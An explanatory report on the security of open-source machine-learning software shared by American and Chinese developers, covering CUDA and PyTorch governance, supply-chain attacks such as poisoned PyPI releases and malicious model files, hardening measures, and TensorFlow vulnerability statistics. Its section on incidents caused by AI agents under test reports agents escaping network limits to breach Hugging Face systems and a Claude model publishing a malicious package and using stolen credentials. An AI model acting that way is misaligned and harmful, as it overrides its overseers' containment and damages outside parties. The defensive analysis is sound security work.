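# Securing the open-source machine-learning software that American and Chinese developers share

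## What machine-learning software do American and Chinese developers share?

Machine-learning software is the code developers use to train an AI model and then run it for users. Most companies write only a small part of it themselves, on top of drivers, libraries and tools that other people wrote. Developers in Hangzhou and San Francisco often install the same versions of these. The United States and China compete over AI, and each government limits what its own people may sell to the other country or use from it, but their programmers still share this code. A vulnerability, which is an error in the code that an attacker can use, endangers both countries, and fixing it protects both.

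Is the upkeep of this common base already a form of security cooperation between the two rivals? And could there be more of it?

The security of the shared software depends largely on who owns each piece and who may change it. A *dependency* is a piece of software that another piece needs in order to run, and a training job can have hundreds of them, stacked in layers. The important ones are easiest to understand by following a single job up from the chip.

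### The driver and CUDA

Suppose a company wants to train an existing language model further on its own documents, using a server with eight NVIDIA GPUs (the processors on which most such training runs). The server's operating system, usually Linux, cannot use a GPU without a driver, the software that passes instructions to the hardware. NVIDIA writes the driver in two parts. The kernel modules run inside the core of the operating system, where a flaw can do the most damage. The user-space part runs outside the core, alongside ordinary programs, and includes CUDA, NVIDIA's system for general computation on its GPUs.

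In 2022 NVIDIA began publishing the source code of the kernel modules in its driver under two open-source licences, MIT and GPL. These licences let anyone, in any country, read, change and share the code, subject to a few conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. According to NVIDIA's driver documentation, the open modules are now installed by default, and they are the only kind available for Blackwell and later generations of chips.

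NVIDIA controls the official driver even though the code is open source. Outsiders can propose changes on GitHub, where NVIDIA publishes the code, and NVIDIA's engineers review them and may include them in a later release. The public code is a snapshot of a codebase that NVIDIA keeps in house, so an outsider's contribution may never appear as a separate entry in the public history. A company can also repair its own copy without asking anyone, but it must then run that copy with NVIDIA's other driver components from the same release, because mixed versions do not work together.

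CUDA itself is mostly closed. NVIDIA said in the 2022 announcement that the user-space part would stay closed source and ship as prebuilt binaries, which are machine code without the readable source code. Under NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the licence agreement for the CUDA Toolkit, a customer may install the toolkit and modify its sample code. The customer may not modify, decompile or otherwise reverse engineer the rest, and may develop applications only for systems with NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA decides whether to supply patches. It may also end the licence if it decides to stop providing the toolkit in a particular country, in which case users there must stop using it and destroy their copies. The MIT licence on the kernel modules has no such clause.

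NVIDIA publishes the source code of some parts of CUDA on GitHub. These include NCCL, the library that the eight GPUs in the example use to exchange results during training, and the CUDA Core Compute Libraries, a collection of C++ building blocks for parallel algorithms. Anyone can read this code and suggest corrections, but the runtime these libraries use to reach the GPU remains closed.

Outsiders still find flaws in the closed part without seeing its source, because the way a program behaves when it opens a malformed file can reveal an error. But they can do little beyond reporting the flaw to NVIDIA and waiting for a fix. The usual procedure is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the developers privately and the details become public only once a fix exists. NVIDIA thanks finders by name on its security pages, where people from Tencent, Ant Group, Huawei Cloud and Tsinghua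 University are listed alongside people from Google, Microsoft and Cisco. One entry credits a researcher at Sichuan University with finding a flaw. *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)*, from the South Korean security company AhnLab, places that flaw in nvJPEG, a CUDA library for decoding images. No one outside NVIDIA, including the researcher, could lawfully publish a corrected nvJPEG. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* for the CUDA Toolkit (September 2025) covers 11 flaws, which users fix by downloading NVIDIA's update.

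### PyTorch and the tools around it

Few developers write CUDA code directly. Most describe their model in Python using PyTorch, a framework that turns the description into GPU operations and calculates how to adjust the model's parameters at each step of training. Engineers at Facebook (now Meta) created PyTorch. The PyTorch Foundation now hosts it, as part of the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. The code is under the BSD licence, another open-source licence with very light conditions. Contributors keep the copyright in what they write, so no single company owns the whole.

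The original project, from which everyone else takes the code, is called *upstream*. A company in Shenzhen can privately fix a flaw in its own copy of PyTorch, but if it fixes the flaw upstream, every user of the next release gets the repair. *Maintainers* are the people with the right to accept changes upstream and publish new releases. Under PyTorch's published governance rules, each part of the code, or module, has a group of maintainers. A smaller group of core maintainers can overrule them, and one lead core maintainer decides when the core group cannot agree. Anybody may submit a change. A routine change needs approval from only one maintainer, while a substantial one needs a public discussion first.

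A 2025 copy of PyTorch's maintainer list covers about thirty modules and libraries, so who reviews a fix depends on where the flaw is. For example, a fix to the code that spreads training over several GPUs would go to a group of twelve active maintainers.

Maintainers hold their position as individuals, on merit. A company cannot buy the position, even by paying for a seat on the foundation's governing board, as Chinese and American firms now do. On paper, an engineer at Alibaba has the same route to influence over the code as an engineer at Meta. However, these rules date from an earlier release and describe a final step in accepting changes that only Facebook employees could trigger. The rules include a promise to look for ways round this, and the restriction may well have changed since.

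Developers need other software besides PyTorch to train and run large models. DeepSpeed, which Microsoft started, divides the training of a large model among many GPUs. Ray, from the University of California, Berkeley, distributes work over many machines. After training, a serving engine loads the model and answers users' requests. Two common serving engines are vLLM, also from Berkeley, and SGLang. All four projects are open source, and each has its own maintainers. The Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026) lists DeepSpeed, Ray and vLLM, but not SGLang, among the PyTorch Foundation's projects.

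### Packages and model files

When a developer types `pip install torch`, the pip program fetches PyTorch and its dependencies from PyPI, the Python Package Index. PyPI is a *package registry*, a public store from which software installs automatically, and is run by the Python Software Foundation, another American non-profit. Anyone can open an account and publish a package, and after that only the account holders for that package can release new versions of it. The ordinary Linux version of PyTorch also installs several of NVIDIA's closed libraries, so a developer may have installed much of the CUDA toolkit without reading its licence.

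The last ingredient is the model that the company wants to train further. It comes from a *model hub*, a site for downloading trained models and datasets. The best known is the American site Hugging Face, and Alibaba runs a Chinese counterpart, ModelScope. The uploader decides what happens to a model on the hub, but the hub's operator can remove it. Users mainly download the model's weights, the numbers that training has produced. Many developers let others modify and republish the weights, so these can be open for reuse even when the developer keeps the training data secret.

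For a long time, PyTorch saved model weights with pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as numbers. Loading a stranger's pickle file can therefore mean running the stranger's code. Safetensors, a newer format, avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of them, but many pickle files remain in circulation.

### How one repair reached users in both countries

PyTorch's developers knew about the danger of pickle and added a safety setting to `torch.load`, the function that opens a saved model. With `weights_only=True`, the function was supposed to accept weights and refuse anything that could run as a program. PyTorch's documentation described this as safe, but Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, showed that it was not. *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (Zhou and Song, 2025), a talk at the DEF CON security conference, describes the attack. The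 restricted mode still accepted TorchScript, PyTorch's format for saving a model together with its program. Zhou and Song found several weaknesses in TorchScript and used them to run commands of their choosing on any machine that loaded their file.

They reported this to PyTorch, an American-hosted project, whose maintainers confirmed it and gave it the number CVE-2025-32434. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw one number so that developers everywhere can be sure they mean the same one. PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. The project published its advisory on 18 April 2025 and credited the discovery to Zhou, an engineer at one of China's largest technology companies. OSV (2025), a database of flaws in open-source packages, reproduces the advisory. NIST's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database,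 is also dated 18 April 2025.

SC Media's *Critical PyTorch vulnerability discovered*, a news item for security staff, passed on the advice to upgrade with pip. Every user who upgraded got the same package, and neither Alibaba nor any American firm had to send the other anything. Because PyTorch's code was open, the finder or any other reader could have drafted the patch, which was impossible with nvJPEG.

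The repair also mattered to people who had never called `torch.load` themselves. The maintainers of vLLM had earlier learned that a malicious model file could run code on a vLLM server, and had turned on `weights_only=True` to prevent it. Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw*, a security company's copy of the follow-up advisory, records that this fix did not work on any server with a PyTorch version older than 2.6.0, and rates the problem's severity at 9.8 out of 10. The error in PyTorch had undone vLLM's fix. The new PyTorch release corrected both, but servers in either country that kept an older version remained vulnerable.

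### How much each country depends on the other

Dependence once seemed to run one way, with Chinese developers relying on American software. In the *South China Morning Post* article *China’s reliance on US-origin platforms for deep learning raises questions*, Hu and Soo described a Shanghai start-up that used Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch instead of Chinese alternatives. Some people in the industry at the time wanted a popular Chinese framework in case the American ones became unavailable.

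Use is hard to measure, because nobody has to register to install an open-source package, and one download may serve many machines or none. The closest thing to a recent national count is the Linux Foundation's September 2026 figure of more than 250 organisations across China that contribute to PyTorch Foundation projects. An organisation that contributes code almost certainly runs the software, and many others must run it without contributing, so the number of users in China is surely far higher. The figure comes from a press release welcoming new paying members from China, which gives no American count for comparison, and it is better read as a sign of how deeply Chinese developers are involved than as a market share.

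The software that American developers get from China consists largely of models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), an opinion piece by a technology-policy lecturer at Georgetown University, reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, and names Perplexity, Cursor, DoorDash and the legal-software firm Harvey as users of Chinese models. It also cites an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models through one account. That share probably overstates their use across American business, since OpenRouter's figures exclude firms that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The piece also quotes an investor's remark that there was an "80% chance" that American start-ups were using a Chinese open-source model, but this is an impression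 from 2025 or earlier, not a survey result. The named companies are better evidence than either number, and are enough to establish that American companies' use of Chinese models is ordinary.

Some shared tools have begun to come from China. ByteDance engineers started verl, an open-source library for the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. American-hosted projects also contain Chinese code. Huawei says it helped start the working group through which PyTorch supports other makers' chips, and that its Ascend processor was the first additional platform supported this way. An American company that installs vLLM or Ray is installing code by Chinese contributors, usually without knowing which lines they wrote.

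## How is shared machine-learning software attacked, and how is it hardened?

Developers install most shared software on trust. Almost nobody reads the code of the hundreds of dependencies behind a training job, and many companies' systems fetch new releases automatically. A *supply-chain attack* exploits this trust by reaching its victims through software they install themselves. American and Chinese developers download packages from the same registry, so one tampered release can harm people in both countries within hours.

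An attacker can poison a release, hide code in a model file or exploit a flaw that several projects share. Maintainers and registries respond with *hardening*, which means changing software, or how they release it, to make it more difficult to tamper with or exploit.

### Poisoned releases

An early attack on shared machine-learning software hit PyTorch in December 2022. Alongside its stable releases, the project publishes a nightly build, an automatic daily version with the newest changes. The Linux nightly build depended on a package named torchtriton, which PyTorch's team kept on its own download server. Someone uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. Pip gave PyPI's copy precedence, so people who installed the Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December got that package instead of PyTorch's. Security researchers call this *dependency confusion*.

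The false package contained a program that copied details of the machine, login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them to an outside server. According to PyTorch, the program ran only if the user's own code imported the triton package, which PyTorch does not do by default. PyTorch also said that users of the stable releases were safe. The team learned of the problem on 30 December and published removal instructions the next day. To prevent a repeat, it renamed the dependency and put a placeholder package on PyPI. Wiz (2022), a cloud-security company, reported that the false package's creator denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, which the victims had no way to check.

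In several attacks in 2026, the malicious release appeared under the real project's own name, so checking the spelling would not have exposed it. On 24 March, someone put a malicious version of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program call many companies' models in the same way. The login-software company Okta noted that LiteLLM had been downloaded 96 million times in the previous month, and estimated that the malicious version was downloaded hundreds of thousands of times in a little over five hours. The estimate is rough because it assumes that downloads were spread evenly over the month.

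On 11 May a worm, a program that copies itself from victim to victim, began spreading through npm, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI. Researchers call it Mini Shai-Hulud. It started with TanStack, a family of libraries for building web applications, and later reached PyPI. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. The worm stole credentials from machines that installed an infected package. If those credentials allowed the owner to publish other packages, the worm could infect those too. Security companies' counts of the infected packages range from 160 to more than 400, according to the Russian security magazine Xakep.

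The worm reached Mistral, the French AI developer, among other companies. Mistral (2026) traced the problem to one developer's device. The infected npm versions of its software were harmless because they pointed to a file that did not exist. The infected PyPI version, 2.4.6, did work. On Linux, importing the library started a hidden process that collected credentials. That version stayed on PyPI for roughly three hours. TeamPCP, the group behind the worm, then offered about 450 internal Mistral code repositories for sale at $25,000, while Mistral maintained that the attack had not touched its main repositories or its users' data.

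Microsoft's analysts, as reported by Xakep, found that the malicious Mistral package did nothing on computers set to Russian. On machines linked to Israel or Iran, it had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete everything. The analysts reported no exemption for American or Chinese machines.

The worm also reached the devices of two OpenAI employees. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers used this access to enter some internal code repositories those employees could open, and took a limited amount of credential material. The company hired an outside forensics firm and found no evidence that anyone had reached customer data or altered its products. A few days after the first infections, researchers found the worm's source code on GitHub under the MIT licence, with a message from TeamPCP, and modified copies appeared almost at once.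 A related wave in June, called Miasma, put backdoors into 32 Red Hat packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories, according to SC Media's review of the year's third quarter.

Microsoft's Python packages were attacked twice. On 19 May someone uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft library for running long tasks on its cloud. The second attack, on 17 November, hit Agent Framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* puts the package's downloads at 192,534 a month. The two malicious releases ran their hidden code every time Python started, whether or not anyone used the framework. The framework kept working normally, so users had little reason to suspect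 anything.

The two releases were online for less than an hour in total. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates from average download rates that they may have had about 150 downloads. Some probably came from security scanners. But one infected build server can expose a whole company's credentials, so the download count is a poor measure of the harm.

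### Model files that run code

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Some objects can be rebuilt only by calling a function, so the file can specify a function and its inputs. Python follows these instructions as it opens the file and, by default, does not restrict which functions they can call. An attacker can specify one that starts other programs, and the victim sees only a model loading. Pickle, which was never meant for files from strangers, calls functions by design, so a patch to Python cannot simply remove this behaviour.

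PyTorch's `weights_only` setting was meant to remove the danger by allowing only a short list of functions needed to rebuild tables of numbers and stopping with an error at anything else. Zhou and Song's TorchScript file got past it because PyTorch sent that kind of file to a different loader, which did not apply the list.

The OSV entry covers versions 2.5.1 and earlier. The severity score is 9.3 or 9.8 out of 10, depending on the edition of the scoring system. Since version 2.6.0, the restricted mode has refused TorchScript files and has been on by default, so it also protects people who have never heard of the setting. Some older model files contain other kinds of objects and no longer open in this mode, so a developer in a hurry may turn it off.

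Criminals have hidden malware in model files to attack users of both countries' software. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found three packages on PyPI that were presented as tools for Alibaba's AI services but contained no working AI code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Machine Learning Model Attack Discovered on PyPI*, the attackers had hidden an information-stealing program inside PyTorch model files, which the packages opened as soon as they were installed. The program also looked for signs that the victim used AliMeeting, a Chinese video-conferencing tool, so the attackers were probably targeting developers in China. The packages were downloaded about 1,600 times before they disappeared from PyPI.

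In May 2026, attackers copied the description of Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had just released to find and remove personal information in text, and posted the copy on Hugging Face under a similar name. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the fake became the site's top trending model, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated both numbers. The model's weights were harmless, but the description told users to run a small setup script, which installed malware on Windows.

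HiddenLayer, the security company that analysed the fake, found six more repositories with a similar script. Some had names that suggested DeepSeek and Qwen models, so people looking for Chinese models were also targets. HiddenLayer also found that the operation shared a server address with a campaign that used ValleyRAT, a tool that researchers attribute to a Chinese hacking group called Silver Fox. A shared address is weak evidence of who was responsible, and HiddenLayer said only that the campaigns were possibly linked.

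### One flaw in several projects

Projects borrow from one another, so the same mistake can turn up in software from companies that have never worked together. In April 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks found one in three open-source libraries, NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS and Apple's FlexTok. All three read a model's metadata, the settings that come with its weights, and passed it to the same outside library, which used it to choose what code to run. Nothing checked that the metadata contained only settings, so an attacker could put code in it that would run when someone loaded the model.

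The three companies had to fix their libraries separately. Apple changed FlexTok in June, Salesforce fixed Uni2TS in July, and NVIDIA released NeMo 2.3.2, so all three libraries were safe from this flaw by the end of July 2025. TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked* reports that Palo Alto had seen no sign of real attacks by December, so "hacked" in the headline is an overstatement. Models that use these libraries had more than ten million downloads on Hugging Face.

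A mistake that several projects have each made is harder to repair than the error in `torch.load`. That error was in one place, so one PyTorch release corrected it for everybody, including vLLM's users. A repeated mistake has to be fixed in each project separately, and another project that passes untrusted settings to the same library in the same way will stay vulnerable until somebody thinks to check it.

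### Incidents caused by AI agents under test

In 2026, AI agents also caused such incidents while companies were testing their abilities. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating got past the limits on their network access and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to SC Media, they ran code on 41 machines that process datasets and accessed private repositories and credentials. Hugging Face hosts models from both Chinese and American developers, so a break-in there puts both at risk.

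Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that one of its Claude models had published a malicious package to PyPI during a cybersecurity evaluation. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers outside the test. One of them was a security company's malware scanner (Sharma 2026, *Anthropic Incident*). The scanner had installed the package to inspect it, which exposed credentials that the model then used against the company.

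Neither company had meant to attack outsiders. But the people who run a registry or a hub need the same defences whether a harmful package comes from a criminal or from an experiment gone wrong.

### Safer file formats

Safetensors files contain no code for the loader to run. Anyone who can refuse every other format therefore completely avoids the risk of a pickle file running malicious code when loaded, and no longer needs to worry about settings like `weights_only`. The PyTorch Foundation now hosts the format as one of its projects.

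Safetensors does not protect users from code that arrives beside the weights. The fake Privacy Filter would also have worked with weights in safetensors, because the malware came from the setup script. The fake Alibaba packages opened their own pickle files with their own code, so the victim could not choose the format. The flaw in NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok was in how the libraries handled a model's settings. A file format also cannot show whether somebody trained the model to behave badly.

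### Signing

A digital signature lets a user check that a file has not changed since it was signed, and that the signer had a particular secret key. This stops an attacker who alters a package on its way to the user, for example on a third party's copy of the registry. It does not stop someone who has stolen the key, or a trusted maintainer who signs something harmful. In the 2024 case of XZ Utils, a compression tool on many Linux systems, a trusted maintainer had planted a *backdoor*, a weakness deliberately added to software for later use.

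Even a possible theft of signing keys can cause a lot of trouble. In May, attackers who had infected two laptops at OpenAI entered repositories containing the certificates with which the company signs its apps, including those for Windows, macOS and iOS. OpenAI found no malicious software signed with the certificates, but replaced them all as a precaution. Cancelling the old macOS certificate immediately might have caused Apple's system to block new downloads of genuine OpenAI apps. OpenAI therefore arranged for Apple's approval process to reject new software signed with that certificate, and gave all Mac users of its apps until 12 June to update.

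### Provenance attestations, and why they failed in May 2026

A *provenance attestation* is a signed record of where and how a release was built, including its source repository. The build service, which turns source code into a finished package, produces the record automatically. A user's tools can then reject a package labeled PyTorch that was not built from PyTorch's repository.

SLSA (2026), a project that publishes graded security requirements for building software, requires at Level 2 that a hosted build service produce and sign the record of how a package was built. This works well against dependency confusion, because an impostor can copy a package's name but cannot obtain a record from the real project's repository. A signed record would have exposed the false torchtriton in 2022 if PyTorch's package had come with such records and pip had checked for them. Checking the record can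 also expose a release that an attacker uploads from a private computer.

The TanStack attackers got round this by running their code inside the project's own release process. They proposed a change to TanStack's public code, as any outsider may. One of the project's automated checks ran the proposed code with the project's privileges, and the code left altered files in a cache, a store of components that later builds reuse to save time. The next time TanStack's release process ran, it picked up the altered files and ran the attackers' code on the build machine. That code took the temporary credential that proves the machine's identity and used it to sign and publish the malicious packages.

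The attestations on those packages were genuine, and they correctly recorded that the packages came from TanStack's repository, through its release process, on the usual build service. A user who checked them would have found nothing wrong, because the attestations did not record the outsider's code in the cache.

Several reports, including Xakep's, said the packages had SLSA Level 3 attestations. SLSA disputes this and puts npm's built-in records at Level 2. Level 3 also requires the build service to isolate builds, so that no build can alter a cache that another uses or reach the signing credentials. The TanStack attack altered a shared cache and reached the credentials. SLSA has its own reputation to defend, but its requirements are specific and forbid what the attack depended on, so a Level 3 service would probably have blocked it.

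Level 3 has limits, which SLSA acknowledges. It does not cover the badly configured check that first let the attackers in, and they could have used that opening to steal publishing credentials by other means. It also does not verify that the source is free of malicious code. On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by using a shared set of build steps instead of writing their own, so they must trust whoever maintains those steps.

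A much simpler check, an alert when a failed release run publishes new packages, could have caught the attack. TanStack's own tests detected a problem, and both of the runs that published malicious packages to npm ended in failure. SLSA estimates that such an alert would have gone off within minutes.

Another safeguard is for a second party to rebuild the package from the same source on separate machines. The second builder does not share the first one's cache, so an attack on that cache does not affect the second build. If a project's builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces an identical file, developers can compare the two packages and treat any difference as a warning. This comparison can detect a corrupted build but not corrupted source code, because both builders would produce the same bad package.

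### Short-lived publishing credentials

Many maintainers upload releases with an API token, a long string that works like a password until somebody cancels it. Anyone who copies the token from a laptop can publish under the project's name. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* found that the attacker who compromised durabletask in May had used a stolen PyPI token to upload the packages directly, with no matching change in Microsoft's repository. StepSecurity reported that Microsoft had confirmed the attack and withdrawn the three malicious versions. In June attackers did the same to pantheon-agents with a stolen long-lived token, according to Averlon's *GHSA-93qj-5q5v-3c2h*.

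PyPI's Trusted Publishing lets maintainers release a package without keeping a permanent token that could be stolen from a laptop. They name the one build process that may release the package, and each time that process runs, PyPI gives it a token that expires within minutes.

Mistral's project already used Trusted Publishing, which relies on short-lived tokens, when the malicious version 2.4.6 appeared. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) records that the upload bypassed that process and matched no commit or release run in the repository. Some other credential must therefore still have had permission to publish. A project that adopts short-lived tokens also needs to revoke its old ones, because anyone who steals one can still publish with it.

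Attackers can also steal short-lived tokens while they are still valid. The TanStack attackers stole one from the build machine and used it immediately. The malicious code in Microsoft's Agent Framework package tried to steal stored tokens and also sent requests from the infected machine to the cloud service for new ones. Nobody has confirmed that any of these requests succeeded. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* reports a finding by the software company JFrog that one kind of request contained a mistake and would have failed.

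Eric Paulsen of Coder, a maker of development software, told Help Net Security that companies should treat such a build machine as a credential. He recommends deleting the build environment after every job and blocking connections to any address not on an approved list. Blocking connections is meant to stop an attacker from sending out stolen credentials.

### Pinned versions and waiting periods

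A developer can *pin* a dependency by naming the exact version to install instead of accepting the newest one. Okta found that the malicious LiteLLM release affected only people who installed or upgraded during those few hours and had not pinned an earlier version. Developers can pin dependencies for free, without help from the maintainers or the registry.

Pinning a version also preserves its flaws. A server pinned to PyTorch 2.5.1 is safe from a poisoned 2.7 but still vulnerable to the `torch.load` attack. Developers have to update the pin regularly, and each update requires them to trust a new release.

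Some package managers can refuse any release younger than a chosen age, which deals with part of this problem. The malicious versions of Agent Framework, LiteLLM and Mistral's library were all off PyPI in under six hours, so a one-day delay would have kept them out. The false torchtriton lasted about five days, so blocking it would have taken a longer delay. A delay also holds back genuine security fixes, unless the developer makes an exception for them.

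OpenAI had begun introducing this setting in stages after an earlier incident, but the two employees' devices had not yet received it when the TanStack attack happened. OpenAI says the new configuration would have stopped the download.

Waiting also works only if someone else examines new packages as soon as they appear, which is how three security companies caught the malicious Agent Framework releases. This work helps users everywhere, but it is risky, as the scanner in the Anthropic incident showed.

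### Quarantine and clean-up

When PyPI's staff learn of a malicious release, they can *quarantine* it so that pip can no longer install it. This protects everyone who installs directly from PyPI, in any country. It can be quick. The first malicious version of Agent Framework lasted 31 minutes, according to TechRadar. Two minutes later the attacker, who still had the right to publish, uploaded another, which lasted about eight minutes. Staff can also quarantine a whole project, as they did with Mistral's. This prevents further uploads but also stops users from installing the good versions.

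Quarantining a release on PyPI does not remove copies already stored elsewhere. Mistral advised its users to search their private mirrors, caches and stored system images for the bad version. This matters particularly in China, where many developers install Python packages from domestic mirrors, such as the one at Tsinghua University. A mirror that copies a malicious release during the few hours it is on PyPI may keep serving it until the mirror's next update.

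Stolen credentials also remain usable until they are replaced. After the May attack, Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, replaced the credentials it believed the worm had taken but missed one, and it later published a review of the ransom incident that followed. For Agent Framework, Microsoft advised affected developers to rebuild their systems from scratch and replace every key, because going back to a clean version was not enough. KBY Technologies relays a warning from JFrog that even uninstalling the package with pip would run the hidden code again.

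Microsoft has not explained how the attacker obtained the right to publish. It closed the framework's source repository as a precaution. At the end of November, it still could not say when the repository would reopen, according to *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* in the Finnish electronics magazine ETN.

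## What security work have engineers in both countries already done on the same code?

People at Chinese and American organisations have been finding flaws in the same machine-learning software for years. The public record for TensorFlow, a large framework that Google released as open source in 2015, lists most of the people who found its flaws. Companies in both countries built products on TensorFlow, but PyTorch has since replaced it as the main framework for new models. TensorFlow's record is therefore mostly of historical interest, but it is detailed enough to count the findings.

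### Who reported flaws in TensorFlow

TensorFlow lists its security advisories in one table, which gives the type of flaw, the versions affected and, usually, who reported it. The figures below are counts of the rows whose "Reported by" column names a company, university or research institute in China.

| Year | Advisories | Naming a Chinese organisation | Share | Organisations named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
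| 2018 | 7 | 7 | 100% | Tencent 7 |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | 50% | Baidu 1 |
| 2020 | 34 | 28 | 82% | Qihoo 360 27, Alipay 1 |
| 2021 | 200 | 176 | 88% | Qihoo 360 90, Baidu 84, both together 2 |
| 2022 | 170 | 36 | 21% | Qihoo 360 20, universities and institutes 13, Baidu 3 |
| 2023 | 20 | 15 | 75% | Qihoo 360 15 |
| Total | 433 | 263 | 61% | |

Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, appears on 154 of the 433 advisories, more than any other organisation. Baidu, a Chinese search engine company, appears on 90.

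The count is based on where people worked, not their nationality. Many rows give only a personal name or the words "Reported on GitHub", and six rows from 2022 credit "multiple authors". None of these rows count as Chinese, so the true share could be higher. Some advisories counted as Chinese also credit other people.

A few individuals account for much of the total. Yakun Zhang of Baidu is named on 85 of the 200 advisories for 2021. In 2022 Neophytos Christou of Brown University, in the United States, is named on 36, as many as all the Chinese organisations together that year. The swings between years probably reflect what a handful of researchers were working on more than either country's policy. Baidu's count fell from 86 advisories in 2021 to three in 2022, and the table lists no reason.

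The Chinese share fell in 2022 partly because others reported more flaws. Researchers at American universities appear on 55 advisories that year, including 42 with researchers from Brown, and TensorFlow's own team found another 39 flaws.

### Working on the same functions

People in the two countries sometimes found flaws in the same few lines of code. TensorFlow has a function called SparseCountSparseOutput, which counts how often each value occurs in a table that is mostly empty. Seven advisories between 2020 and 2022 concern this function:

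- two from 2020 credit Qihoo 360 and "variant analysis", which means searching the code for other cases of a known mistake
- one from 2021 credits Yakun Zhang and Ying Wang of Baidu
- a second from 2021 was an internal discovery by TensorFlow's team
- a third from 2021 credits Qihoo 360
- two from 2022 credit Faysal Hossain Shezan of the University of Virginia.

TensorFlow's code for boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, also needed more than one round of repairs. In 2021 Qihoo 360 reported that this code did not check its inputs properly. A 2022 advisory, "More incomplete validation in boosted trees code", credits both Yu Tian of Qihoo 360 and Shezan. The table does not show whether they worked together or reported the problem independently.

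Ten of Qihoo 360's 27 advisories from 2020 are the closest thing to joint work in the table. They list variant analysis, a search for more flaws of the same type, beside the company's name. A later row uses the phrase "internal variant analysis", so TensorFlow's own team probably did these searches too. If so, a report from a Chinese company prompted TensorFlow's developers to look for related flaws, and they credited the company for what they found.

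### How serious the flaws were

The number of advisories is a poor guide to their importance. Fifteen of the flaws that Qihoo 360 found and TensorFlow fixed in version 2.5.0 were the same mistake, a division by zero, in different parts of TensorFlow Lite, the version for phones and other small devices. Each got its own advisory, and one scored only 2.5 out of 10 for severity. Another flaw that Qihoo 360 found, fixed in the same release, let a program read memory it should not have been able to reach and scored 7.1.

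Most of the flaws came from functions that did not check their inputs. For example, one TensorFlow function prints numbers up to a set limit. Yu Tian reported that when the limit was zero, the function tried to read from an invalid address and crashed. A crash like this hardly matters to someone running their own model on their own computer, because they would only be disrupting their own work. It matters more to a company that lets customers send in inputs or models, since one customer could stop the service for everybody.

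According to the oldest rows of TensorFlow's table, Tencent's Blade Team found flaws in how TensorFlow opened images, configuration files and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model. These early reports concerned the danger of opening files from untrusted sources, which later appeared with pickle too.

*Security Advisories for tensorflow in pypi*, an open ecosyste.ms database that includes GitHub's severity ratings, lists one TensorFlow flaw for 2023 as critical, two as moderate and the rest as high. All 15 that Qihoo 360 reported were rated high. TensorFlow's table names no reporter for the critical flaw. Almost all the ratings for late 2022 are moderate.

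Severity ratings depend heavily on who does the scoring. In late 2022 Yu Tian reported a flaw in a function called MirrorPadGrad. GitHub rated it moderate, but stack.watch, a site that collects published vulnerability data, scores it 7.5 out of 10, or high, in *Tensorflow Google Tensorflow Open source machine learning / AI library*. By stack.watch's figures, TensorFlow's average score rose from 6.6 in 2021 to 7.8 in 2023. Average scores cannot show whether one country's engineers found more serious flaws than the other's, because the two groups reported in different years and the scoring may also have changed.

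There is also no sign that criminals used these flaws widely. RadicalNotion.AI's *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* counts 432 CVE records for TensorFlow since 2019. None is in the catalogue of flaws known to have been used in attacks kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. However, 260 have public exploit code, which would make old versions easier to attack. Their absence from CISA's catalogue is weak evidence of safety, because attacks can go unnoticed.

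### From report to repair

Chinese organisations found many of the vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, and TensorFlow's own team fixed them. In the advisories, the team writes "We have patched the issue" and identifies the public code change that fixed it.

In 2021, Yakun Zhang reported that a specially made model file could crash TensorFlow Lite. The flaw, CVE-2021-37689, has a severity score of 7.8. GCVE's public vulnerability database covers the group of flaws it belongs to on the page *Google TensorFlow 2.6.0 Release Candidate 0*. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0 and copied the fix into 2.5.1, 2.4.3 and 2.3.4 for users who had not moved to the newest version. This copying, called backporting, is extra work for the maintainers, but it lets a company with a product built on an older release get the fix without rebuilding the product.

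In March 2023, TensorFlow put most of that year's security fixes, including those for flaws Qihoo 360 found, into both versions 2.12.0 and 2.11.1.

It is harder to establish how quickly this happened, because TensorFlow's table has no dates and CVE records show when a flaw became public, not when the finder reported it to the project. Without the report date, nobody can calculate how long users remained exposed after the developers knew about the flaw.

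Stack.watch lists 22 TensorFlow flaws for 2023, one for 2024, two for 2025 and none so far for 2026. The code may have improved, but researchers have also had less reason to look for flaws in it since PyTorch took TensorFlow's place.

### What has happened since in PyTorch and other software

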